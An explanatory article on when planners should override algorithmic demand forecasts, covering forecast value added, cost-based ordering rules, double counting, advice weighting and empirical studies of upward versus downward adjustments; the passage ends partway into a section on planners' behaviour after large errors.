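# Human override of algorithmic forecasts in operational planning

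## Forecasts, planners and events missing from the data

Human override of algorithmic forecasts means replacing or adjusting a computer model's forecast before an organisation acts on it. It is routine in operational planning, the short-range work of deciding how much stock to order, how many people to roster, which vehicles to send where and how much power to have ready. These decisions depend on future quantities, such as next Saturday's grocery sales or this evening's electricity demand, which many organisations use software to estimate from past data.

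The baseline forecast is the number the model produces. The planner is the person who turns that forecast into orders, rosters, routes or capacity. An override is any change the planner makes to the forecast before doing so. The data team builds, feeds, retrains and monitors the model.

Letting planners change a forecast can help because they sometimes have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the model lacks, such as news of a strike, a concert or a road closure. However, people also change forecasts when they have no such information. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, call judgment a "double-edged sword" because forecasters can spot a break with the past that a model with fixed parameters will miss, but they also see patterns where none exist. An organisation can therefore go wrong through algorithm aversion,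 where people give a forecast less weight than its accuracy warrants, or through automation complacency, where they stop checking it because it is usually right.

Overriding forecasts is common. In *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) averaged company surveys published between 2003 and 2015. About 36% of forecasts were model forecasts that someone had adjusted, and 28% came from statistical methods alone.

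### One planning cycle

Sroginis also followed the whole cycle at a large British retailer of household and fast-moving goods, using data and interviews from 2017 to 2019. The company carried around 50,000 SKUs (stock keeping units, the distinct products counted in inventory), of which only 20,000 were regular lines and the rest were new or seasonal.

Each week, a forecasting module made by the software firm SAP computed a baseline forecast for every SKU in every store from a rolling 120 weeks of sales, the year's promotion plan and a calendar of events. For ordinary weeks it used a weighted mean of past sales. For promotions and holidays it used a regression with an indicator variable for each event, equal to 1 during the event and 0 otherwise, so that sales during past events determined how far the forecast moved for the next one. Forecasts reached six to 34 weeks ahead, depending on whether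 the product was imported and whether it was on promotion.

The planner then reviewed the forecast on a chart that showed sales and forecasts, with coloured markers for promotions and holidays. Planners could overwrite the number, add or subtract a fixed amount, or scale it by a percentage, and they usually scaled it. The reasons were mostly weather, revised promotions and special events. A single store received about 600 adjustments a month on average, with a sharp peak before Christmas. The software split the resulting weekly figures into daily ones, which determined orders, stock control and staff schedules. Actual sales were then added to the history for the next run.

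At that last step, an organisation could find out whether its planners help by comparing the baseline and overridden forecasts with actual sales. The difference between the two forecasts' errors is the forecast value added. The retailer could not easily calculate it. Only the final one-week-ahead forecasts from the past six months were easy to extract, so the company could not check accuracy at the longer horizons on which it ordered. The screen also showed no marketing information or weather predictions, and planners kept track of such reasons by hand. This evidence comes from one company with one generation of software, and Sroginis cautions against generalising from it, though other studies of retailers describe the same process.

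### Two places to intervene

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, and an order is a choice about what to do. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement drawn up by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, makes the point that forecasts should guide inventory decisions without being a decision rule. Lead times, service targets, physical constraints and the firm's appetite for risk also come in. In a simple replenishment rule the link looks like this:

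order = forecast demand until the next delivery + reserve stock − stock on hand or on its way

A planner can change the forecast and let the rule recompute the order, or leave the forecast alone and change the order directly.

News about demand belongs in the forecast, but news about supply usually calls for changing the order instead. An experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) illustrates the difference. In one arrangement, a language model recommended an order quantity and a person set the final one. People often departed from the recommendation just after a spike in demand. They also raised it when earlier orders had been lost but the model still counted them as on the way. Demand had not changed in that second situation, so the order needed correcting, not the forecast.

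Store managers also frequently override machine-made staff rosters, according to the *OM Forum* statement, because they know local conditions, what individual employees can do, and which constraints are hard or soft. Many of the final rosters break the availability limits recorded in the system. A manager may break a limit because they know an employee is happy to start an hour early, not because they disagree with the forecast of customer numbers.

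Whether a planner adjusts the forecast or the order matters because one forecast often feeds several decisions. Raising the forecast can also increase the order, the warehouse roster and the number of vans, whereas if the planner raises only the order, the goods may arrive with nobody to unload them. The opposite mistake is to raise the forecast for fear of running out of stock. The forecast then includes the planner's preference about risk as well as expected demand, and the ordering rule adds reserve stock on top. Fildes and colleagues summarise work by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov in which forecasters tended to overestimate sales because they failed to separate the sales forecast from the demand plan.

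Some changes to a forecast don't affect the decision. A product that ships in boxes of 24 needs three boxes whether the forecast is 63.5 units or 65.3. Some newer systems compute the plan directly from supply and demand data, without a separate forecast, so planners can override only the plan itself.

### How far planning is automated in late 2026

Planning still usually pairs an algorithm's forecast with a person. Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that people are still needed to interpret the outputs of predictive systems and to act across software that does not connect. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells such software, so he has little reason to understate how far automation has come.

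Most figures on the future of automated planning are forecasts by a consultancy, Gartner, and are best read as informed guesses. Gibson (2026), in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, reported Gartner's October prediction that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate some supply chain planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. In Gartner's survey of 243 senior leaders at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, 83% of the organisations had spent $3 million or more on automating planning, so money is not the obstacle. Gartner expects routine decisions such as replenishment to be automated first, and people to keep making decisions about network design and inventory policy.

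The same firm has made bolder predictions. In March Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of supply chain disruptions would be resolved without human intervention by 2031, and in April Gartner (2026) expected 60% of enterprises with supply chain software to have adopted features based on AI agents by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. These percentages measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict the October figure. But one would expect automation to come late to disruptions. According to the *OM Forum* statement, automated forecasting and replenishment work well in steady conditions and falter when something unexpected happens, as in the COVID-19 pandemic. For forecasting alone, Gartner (2025) predicted that 70% of large organisations would use AI-based methods by 2030, with the goal of "touchless" forecasting, which needs no frequent manual input or regular intervention.

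Software has also begun to take over the review. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the travel company Trip.com in which an AI agent looks up holidays and past episodes, then edits a copy of the baseline forecast. The original stays locked, and the system logs every edit with its evidence, which is a fuller record than the British retailer could reconstruct for its own planners.

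### Four kinds of missing event

An unmodelled event is one that will change the outcome but is not adequately represented in the model's inputs or history. The reasons for this gap and the remedies for it vary.

Planners sometimes know about events that nobody has recorded in the data. A driver mentions that a bridge will close on Thursday, or a store manager hears that the factory across the road is sending its workers home. Overriding the forecast is the quickest way to include this knowledge in the plan, and for a one-off event it may be the only way.

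Sometimes an event is on record, but the forecasting model does not receive the information. *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in e-commerce operations at ByteDance. Business teams kept databases of campaigns, holidays and seller incentives, so sales were often recorded well in advance. But the entries were free text full of abbreviations and typing errors, which ordinary software could not reliably match to a forecasting variable. In the system built to solve this, a language model reads the entries and writes a short standard summary for each date, which a conventional forecasting model takes as an input. During event periods, this cut the average size of the error by up to 57% compared with the best existing industrial method. The system has run in production since March 2025. An override can also fill this kind of gap, but if a planner has to enter the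 same promotion every month, a data connection should supply it instead.

The gap can persist even when the model includes the event, if the event is too rare to learn from. Suppose a regression uses an indicator variable that equals 1 on days when the event occurs. If the event never occurred in the historical data, the regression cannot estimate its effect. If it occurred on only one day, the least-squares estimate of its effect is exactly the difference between that day's actual value and the prediction of a model fitted to all the other days. The estimate therefore includes any effect of rain, a rival's stockout or a broken freezer on the same day. Sroginis notes that events which do not repeat, or are too specific, cannot sensibly become variables.

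Liao and colleagues tested forecasts of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route, using Trip.com data from January 2024 onwards. The models therefore had only two earlier Spring Festivals to draw on when they forecast the festival of February 2026. Prophet, a widely used statistical tool, had the holiday dates but applied a fairly uniform holiday effect that did not match the depth of the slump. Its forecasts missed by 156% on average over the holiday. TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, did not have the dates. It carried the pre-holiday level through the holiday and missed by 263%. The agent scaled its edits to the same point in the previous year's lunar calendar and missed by 33%. One route and one festival cannot establish how well such agents work in general, but the test does show that a model can have the date of an event and still misjudge its effect.

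Finally, nobody knows about some events in advance, such as a warehouse fire or a sudden storm, so no override can anticipate them. An organisation protects itself with reserve stock, spare staff or backup suppliers, which belong in the operational decision rather than the forecast. A planner who adds 5% to every forecast "because something always happens" is presenting a safety margin as part of the forecast. Once someone learns of a fire, a planner may have hours to act on it.

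### The broken leg

The classic argument for sometimes overriding a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he could find. But if an equation gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and one then learns that he has just broken his leg, Meehl thought one should drop the equation.

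The example works because the fracture is an established fact, its effect on cinema-going is large and almost certain, and fractures were too rare among the people in the data for the equation to include them. Few exceptions are as clear-cut. To illustrate what demand planners have to weigh, Sroginis uses, among other statements, a marketing manager's conclusion from market research that customers will react well to a campaign. This is an opinion from someone with an interest in the campaign, and the baseline forecast may already include the usual effect of promotions.

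Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, or "broken legs", so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The evidence came mainly from psychology and medicine, and a planner who has confirmed a road closure has a stronger reason to override a forecast than a clinician with an impression of a patient. Forecasting textbooks still give similar advice. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* tells forecasters to adjust only when they have important information that the statistical model does not include.

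### A concert on Saturday

Most of what planners hear is less certain than an established fact but better founded than a marketing manager's hopes. For example, a grocery warehouse supplies the shops of one town, and its model forecasts that they will need 1,000 cases of goods on Saturday. The planner has learned that a nearby site is due to host its first open-air concert that day. The planner thinks the concert has a 70% chance of going ahead and expects it to add about 300 cases if it does. If the organisers cancel, demand will be normal for a Saturday.

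The concert is private information for now, though it may also appear in the council's list of event permits, which the model does not receive. If the data team connected that list, the model would have the concert's date but no earlier concert from which to estimate an effect, so both the 300 and the 70% would still have to come from the planner's judgment. The planner should also check that the forecast of 1,000 does not already include part of the extra demand, as it could if shops had begun to place larger advance orders and the model used those orders as an input.

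Saturday's demand will therefore be near either 1,000 or 1,300 cases. The planner has to choose a forecast and the number of cases to send before anyone knows which.

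## When an override can improve a forecast or a plan

The best forecast for the concert Saturday depends on how the organisation scores errors. With a 70% chance of 1,300 cases and a 30% chance of 1,000, the mean is

0.7 × 1,300 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 1,210

Forecasting the mean, 1,210, minimises the expected squared error, even though demand won't be close to that number. If the organisation scores forecasts by absolute error, a miss of 200 cases counts twice as much as a miss of 100, not four times as much, and the best forecast is the median, or 50th percentile. Each case the planner adds to 1,000 has a 70% chance of reducing the absolute error by one and a 30% chance of increasing it by one, so the expected error keeps falling until the forecast reaches 1,300. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, recommends aiming a single-number forecast at the most likely outcome or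 about the 50th percentile, both of which are 1,300 here.

### From the forecast to the shipment

The number of cases to send also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missing case costs the business €3 in lost profit and a surplus case costs €1 in handling and waste. The cheapest plan is to cover demand up to the percentile given by

cost of a missing case ÷ (cost of a missing case + cost of a surplus case) = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

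There is only a 30% chance that 1,000 cases will be enough, but 1,300 will be enough whether or not the concert takes place, so the 75th percentile is 1,300.

| Cases | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected cost of sending this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 210 | €630 |
| 1,210 | 18,900 | 126 | €252 |
| 1,300 | 27,000 | 90 | €90 |

The median and the 75th percentile coincide only because the example has two possible outcomes. If the chance of the concert fell to 40%, the mean would be 1,120 and the median 1,000, but the warehouse should still send 1,300. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives the corresponding rule for a yes-or-no choice like this one, which is to act if the probability that the action will be needed is at least the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that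 cost and the cost of failing to act when needed. Here that is 1 ÷ 4, so the extra cases are worth sending whenever the concert has more than a 25% chance of going ahead. A planner who doubts that the concert will happen can therefore be right to send them without changing the forecast.

Raising the forecast instead can put too many cases on the van if the ordering rule already adds reserve stock. Suppose the rule adds 10% to every forecast. With a forecast of 1,210, it sends 1,331 cases, a little above the best quantity. With a forecast of 1,300, it sends 1,430, with 130 cases left over if the concert goes ahead and 430 if it doesn't.

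The same forecast may determine how many temporary pickers the warehouse hires. If existing staff can cover a shortage with overtime, an idle picker may cost three times as much as a missing one. The right staffing level is then the forecast's 25th percentile, which is enough labour for 1,000 cases. A forecast padded to protect the shelves would lead the warehouse to hire too many people. Stocking and staffing need separate safety margins because their costs differ, but both decisions can start from the same unpadded estimate of a 30% chance of 1,000 cases and a 70% chance of 1,300.

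*Human judgment* describes two common ways of mixing up the forecast and the plan. Sales staff sometimes overstate demand so that operations will make more product available. Operations staff sometimes lower a forecast to fit what they can supply, which hides the shortage. If the vans can carry only 1,100 cases and the planner therefore forecasts 1,100, the forecast won't show that another van might be worth hiring.

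### Private information is not enough

Saturday's result can't show whether the planner was right to override the forecast. If the organisers cancel at noon, the override will have made the forecast worse, even though it was a sensible response to what the planner knew. An organisation therefore has to judge overrides over many cases.

Let *e* be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let *h* be the planner's change. The error of the overridden forecast is then *e* + *h*. For a single forecast, the squared error falls only if the change goes in the opposite direction to the error and is less than twice its size. Over many forecasts, the variance of the error becomes

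var(*e* + *h*) = var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2cov(*e*, *h*)

The overrides reduce the variance only if

cov(*e*, *h*) < −½ var(*h*)

The covariance is negative when planners tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Their changes improve the forecasts only if the covariance is negative enough to offset the variation the changes add.

A planner with useful private information can still make forecasts worse. Suppose each change to a forecast has two parts. One reflects real news and cancels an equal part of the model's error. The other is noise, such as a hunch or a reaction to last week's sales, and is unrelated to the error or the news. The variance of the error then changes by the variance of the noise minus the variance of the news. If the news has a standard deviation of 30 cases and the noise has one of 40, the error variance rises by 1,600 − 900 = 700.

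Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal write in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* that much of the information other departments pass to forecasters has no predictive value, or none that anyone has established. OTexts also warns against overriding a forecast to account for a pattern the model seems to have missed, because such patterns are often only random variation.

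Bias needs separate treatment, because a constant error does not affect the variance. The mean squared error is the variance of the error plus the square of its average. If a model forecasts 20 cases too few on an average Saturday, adding 20 to every Saturday forecast reduces the mean squared error by 400. Planners can do this without knowing anything about a particular Saturday, and the data team could make the same correction in the model. Planners can therefore achieve positive forecast value added without using private information.

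Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, make this distinction with data from a retail field experiment in which merchants could change an algorithm's forecasts. The average change was only 0.32, so the merchants did little to correct bias. The variance of their changes was 2,361.16, and the covariance of the changes with the algorithm's errors was −2,064.82. The condition required a covariance below −1,180.58, so the merchants met it comfortably. The net effect on the error variance was

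2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48

The merchants also changed the forecasts by about the right amount. The same figures imply that shrinking every change by 13% would have minimized the variance, but the reduction would have been only about 1,806 instead of 1,768. This is strong evidence that these merchants had useful information and used it well.

The result is still an average over many products. Variance is in squared units, so a few products with large errors can dominate the total, and overrides may have done harm elsewhere in the range. An organisation that repeats the calculation also needs to know true demand. A shop that sells out records only its sales, which can make a correct increase in the forecast look like an error.

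### Counting the same news twice

Adjusting a forecast for a real event can make it less accurate if the model already accounts for that event. Suppose a promotion usually adds 150 cases and is among the model's inputs. The baseline forecast of 1,150 cases already includes the increase, so a planner who adds another 150 double counts the promotion and forecasts 150 cases too many.

In laboratory experiments, *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts* found that forecasters tended to focus on the current statistical forecast and the increase from the last promotion, and to ignore earlier promotions. If the statistical forecast already includes the promotion, adding that increase counts the promotion twice. *Human judgment* notes that good statistical models of promotions now exist, so a promotion is a weaker reason to override than it used to be.

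Double counting can also happen when several people adjust the same forecast. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn that a forecast may pass through several departments that each adjust it for the same reason. A sales manager adds 200 cases for the concert, then the warehouse planner, who has also heard about it, adds 200 more. Neither is wrong about the concert, and an honest record would show a sensible reason for each override.

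Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the harm from overlapping information. In their model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity from many small, equally informative clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who knew the overlap could allow for it, and the AI's estimate could then never make their forecasts worse on average. The person in the model instead treats the two estimates as independent, which gives the shared clues too much weight. The expected squared error is

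1/*T* + 2 × overlap × *a*/*T*²

Here *a* is the precision of the AI's estimate (one divided by the variance of its error). *T* is the sum of *a*, the precision of the person's own estimate, and the precision of what was known beforehand. The second term is the penalty for the overlap.

If the person has fewer than half of the AI's clues, the AI's estimate always makes the person more accurate. If the person has more than half, a weak AI makes them less accurate. For example, suppose the person has 67% of the AI's clues, and both the person's estimate and what was known beforehand have a precision of 1. The AI's estimate then helps only if its precision exceeds 0.68, and above about 1.10, the AI alone is more accurate than the person using it. When the person has more than 75% of the AI's clues, the two together are never more accurate than the better of the two alone.

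At the British retailer that Sroginis studied, the planning software showed planners little information that the model did not already use, so an opinion based on that information would overlap heavily with the forecast.

Amin and colleagues also conclude that using the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But in their model, the clues available to the AI limit how precise it can become. If planners have enough information that never reaches the data, using the AI alone may never become the best choice. Amin and colleagues also assume normally distributed quantities, squared error and a single kind of human mistake, and they leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

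### Fixed weights waste private information

When many people disagree with a model, they settle on a value between their own prediction and the model's. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one version of this naïve advice weighting. The person takes a weighted average of the two predictions and uses the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information.

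Suppose a planner always averages the model's forecast with their own. On an ordinary Saturday, the model forecasts 1,000 cases and the planner, with no particular news, guesses 1,080. The final forecast is 1,040, so the planner has added 40 cases without a good reason. On a Saturday when the concert is certain, the model again forecasts 1,000, but the planner correctly expects 1,300. The final forecast is 1,150, which includes only half of the increase the planner expects. The planner gives the model too little weight on the ordinary Saturday and too much on the day of the concert.

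In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As expected, they tended to average the algorithm's predictions with their own using constant weights, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them, cut the error by 25%. A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut the error by 34%. These were online tasks, so the percentages may not apply to planners with years of experience and a stake in the result.

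This finding seems to conflict with a long-standing result, which *Human judgment* notes, that a simple average of a statistical and a judgmental forecast can be more accurate than either. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out, but the best weights depend on the size of those errors. If the two errors are unrelated, the planner's weight should be the model's mean squared error divided by the sum of the two mean squared errors. With typical errors of 50 cases for the model and 100 for the planner, that weight is 20%. If a concert raises the model's typical error to 300, it becomes 90%. A fixed average is reasonable in ordinary weeks but fails when an unmodelled event comes up, which is when the planner's knowledge matters most.

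Avoiding weights altogether is often simpler. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it does not use. The data team then feeds the answer into the algorithm. The usual question, "what do you expect demand to be?", makes the planner re-estimate the ordinary part of demand, which the model has already estimated better. Asking only about the concert avoids the random error this adds.

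Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the narrower question gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage grows with people's error in processing the data the algorithm already uses, shrinks with their error about the private information, and disappears for a perfectly consistent person. However, a planner has to know what the model includes to answer the question. Otherwise the answer may double count a promotion, just as an ordinary override would.

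Planners could also divide the cases between people and the model instead of combining both opinions on each one. In a fact-checking task, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases. This policy would be risky for events the model doesn't account for. A model with no information about a Saturday concert would forecast that day with its usual narrow margin of error, so the case would never reach the planner. Planners need a way to step in even when the model's own measure of uncertainty is low.

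### Recommendations for people who sometimes ignore them

Some planning software recommends a decision directly, such as an order or a route. Its designers usually calculate the best decision assuming that someone will carry it out. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows what can go wrong if people follow only some of the recommendations.

Their model covers a sequence of decisions in which each choice affects the situation at the next. The person has an established routine, and the algorithm recommends an alternative. At each step, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise follows the routine. Mixing the two in this way can produce a worse result than following either one throughout.

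In one of their examples, the routine earns 0.50 and the algorithm's plan earns 0.55 if the person follows it throughout. The plan begins with an unfamiliar step that pays off only if the person also follows the next recommendation. At that second step, the person's routine leads to a lasting loss. The expected return is

0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

Someone who follows 80% of the recommendations earns 0.38, much less than someone who ignores them all. The plan beats the routine only if θ is above 95%. A warehouse could have the same problem if its software cut Monday's delivery because it had scheduled a small top-up for Wednesday. A planner who accepted the cut but skipped the unfamiliar top-up would run out of stock, which wouldn't have happened under either the old routine or the full plan.

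Partial adherence can help too. If the person's habit at the second step is better than the algorithm's choice, following half of the recommendations earns 0.775, more than either policy would earn alone. This cannot happen if the algorithm's plan is the best possible.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing the recommendation that gives the best result after allowing for θ. In the first example, the software should recommend the existing routine to anyone who follows less than 95% of its advice. They also prove that for any partial level of adherence, there are problems in which ignoring it makes the result arbitrarily worse than the routine. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't indicate how often planners would meet such a problem.

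To use the method, a designer needs to know the routine and have an estimate of θ. The basic version uses the same θ at every step, though Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider versions in which it varies. The model also omits the reason for each deviation, which is a more serious limitation for operational planning. It treats a driver who rejects a route because a bridge has closed the same as one who rejects it out of habit. The method is therefore much better suited to overrides made out of routine than to those prompted by new information.

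Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss an algorithm at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, that recommended box sizes to warehouse workers. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could often use a smaller box. Researchers identified orders on which workers had more than a 50% chance of rejecting the recommendation, and changed the recommendation for those orders. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The overrides were partly a source of information about what the algorithm had missed, which the researchers would have lost if they had treated every override as disobedience.

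People may also follow a recommendation against their better judgment. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a mistake is worse for a person if they made it by going against the algorithm, for instance because it triggers an audit. For the planner who gives the concert a 40% chance, the extra 300 cases are worth sending, because at the organisation's costs the chance only has to exceed 25%. But if the prospect of a reprimand makes a surplus case feel like a €3 loss instead of €1, the planner's threshold rises to 50%, so the cases stay in the warehouse and the planner's private information doesn't affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that software should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is least certain, so that the person has nothing to go against. In planning, it might be easier to stop punishing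 overrides that had a good reason at the time.

In their later paper, McLaughlin and Spiess look for recommendations that help people who follow only some of them. They had participants make 25 simulated hiring decisions and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most successful algorithm was designed for people who would follow it only when they were unsure. People using it did better than either people or any of the algorithms deciding alone. The theory covers only yes-or-no decisions and assumes that a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. A planner who distrusts the software enough to do the opposite of what it recommends would violate that assumption.

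### Human limits on an algorithm's output

An organisation can also use human knowledge to limit an algorithm's decisions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies a rule in which the final decision is the algorithm's number or a cap set by a person, whichever is lower. In the paper's example, an algorithm recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station round the corner charges $4.80 and sets a cap of $5.00, so the final price is $5.00.

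The rule is safe if the cap is no lower than the best decision. The cap then lowers the algorithm's number only when it is too high, and brings it closer to the best decision. If the cap is too low, it can turn a good decision into a bad one. Chen and colleagues find that a cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data while the person's rule stays the same. With enough data, the algorithm learns whatever was useful in the rule.

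Chen and colleagues identify three situations in which a cap can help even with plenty of data. The algorithm may lack relevant information, such as a competitor's price. It may rest on a wrong assumption, for example that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Or the data may contain errors. They analyse these cases using linear regression as the algorithm, so the exact conditions may differ for more flexible models.

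An unmodelled event such as a concert belongs to the first situation, because data from more ordinary Saturdays would not help the model predict its effect. But a cap based on past experience handles such events poorly. If the warehouse's busiest Saturday on record was 1,150 cases, a cap at that level will stop a typing error from producing an order for 10,000. It will also cut the planner's correct figure of 1,300 for the day of the concert to 1,150, unless the planner can lift the cap.

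## What records of past overrides show

Whether a planner should be free to lift such a cap depends on how often their overrides turn out to be right. An organisation can check this by calculating the forecast value added (FVA) of each override:

FVA = |baseline forecast − actual demand| − |overridden forecast − actual demand|

Suppose the planner raises the model's forecast for the concert Saturday from 1,000 cases to 1,210, the concert goes ahead, and the shops need 1,240. The model missed by 240 cases and the planner by 30, so the value added is 240 − 30 = 210 cases.

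If the organisers cancel and the shops need only 1,000, the model is exactly right and the planner is 210 too high. The value added is 0 − 210 = −210 cases. With a 70% chance of the concert, the average over many such Saturdays would be

0.7 × 210 − 0.3 × 210 = 84 cases

The override is therefore worth making, even though it will make the forecast worse three times in ten.

One successful override barely distinguishes an informed planner from one who is guessing. Suppose an informed planner's overrides help 70% of the time and a guesser's help 50% of the time, and a manager thinks a new planner is equally likely to be either. After one successful override, the probability that the new planner is informed rises from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. Even seven successes in ten would be weak evidence, because a guesser does at least that well 17% of the time.

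To combine errors across products that sell in different quantities, analysts often divide each error by actual sales. On the day of the concert, the override cuts the percentage error from 19% to 2%. But this measure treats high and low forecasts differently. Forecasting three units when one sells gives an error of 200%, while forecasting one when three sell gives an error of 67%. Percentage errors therefore exaggerate the harm from upward overrides that go too far, which matters for some of the best-known results.

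### Raising forecasts and lowering them

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers advised managers to leave statistical forecasts alone. *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin) credits Mathews and Diamantopoulos with the first company studies, published from 1986, in which overrides improved accuracy.

The much-cited *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. On average, overrides improved accuracy in three of them. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

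*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes overrides at four companies based in Britain, which were a food manufacturer, the subsidiary of an American drug company, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners at the food manufacturer changed 91% of their forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three companies other than the retailer, the overrides lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

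Many of the changes had little to do with news about demand. Planners studied recent sales closely, often ignored older data, and readily found explanations for random swings. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they see early on, and leave the later ones alone because they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

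More than a third of the upward changes outside the retailer went in the wrong direction: demand was below the baseline forecast that the planner had raised. Fildes and Goodwin looked for evidence that planners had expected promotions to take effect sooner than they did, but found none. They think the most likely cause is optimism, some of it from colleagues in sales and marketing. They also think large changes did better because senior managers notice when one goes wrong, so planners tend to make them only for a good reason.

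They also estimate that the three companies would have cut their percentage error by more than 20 points if planners had been allowed to lower forecasts but not raise them. This figure calls for caution because it comes from the same forecasts that revealed the pattern, assumes planners would have kept making the same downward changes under a ban, and relies on a measure that penalizes high forecasts heavily. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend a ban for most companies, and it would have prevented the planner from allowing for the concert.

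Upward changes by the retailer's planners raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and entering that number as the forecast. If the system forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to avoid running out. If 500 sell, an FVA calculation counts the extra 50 as an error, although holding them may have been sensible. However, the planners had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, and other managers could easily have mistaken their numbers for ordinary forecasts.

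Telling people to keep forecasts separate from availability targets may not be enough. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports on forecasts made by 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, from sales histories modelled on those of two Australian consumer-goods companies. Participants were more inclined to forecast too much during promotions when the product-availability target was high. Earlier experiments had found that these targets influenced people even when they were told to forecast the most likely demand and rewarded for accuracy. Some of the upward bias in company records may therefore come from planners trying to keep products in stock, not from optimism about sales.

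The same pattern appeared when planners worked from an AI forecast. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts for a large European retailer, one for each product, store and day in 2019. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in planners' decisions to override. Planners often made large increases, many of which were inaccurate. Large reductions were rarer but generally more accurate. On average, the planners did not improve accuracy. The sample is large, but it covers one retailer in one year, and its forecasts are far from independent because a single mistaken belief about a promotion can affect thousands of store forecasts.

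The broadest evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Overrides typically improved bias and accuracy for only just over half of SKUs. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the model lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

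Improving just over half of SKUs suggests that the planners' changes were more than noise, because random changes would, given enough forecasts, make most SKUs worse. But part of the improvement may come from correcting a constant bias in the model, which requires no private information. Some planners do much better than this average. In the field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants' changes closely offset the algorithm's errors.

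Results also varied between the six datasets. Citing a 2023 version of the study, Fahimnia and colleagues give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added. These figures appear to be the shares of SKUs that improved. An organisation therefore can't assume that its planners are close to the average. The pooled results are more useful for deciding what to check, starting with upward changes.

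### After a badly wrong override

Petropoulos and colleagues tested whether planners become more careful after a bad mistake, using monthly sales forecasts from October 2004 to October 2006 for 774 products of a multinational drug company. Planners had changed 98% of the forecasts. Of more than 18,000 overrides, 49% improved accuracy.

Petropoulos and colleagues measure each override as a share of the correction the model needed:

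β = (overridden forecast − baseline forecast) ÷ (actual demand − baseline forecast)

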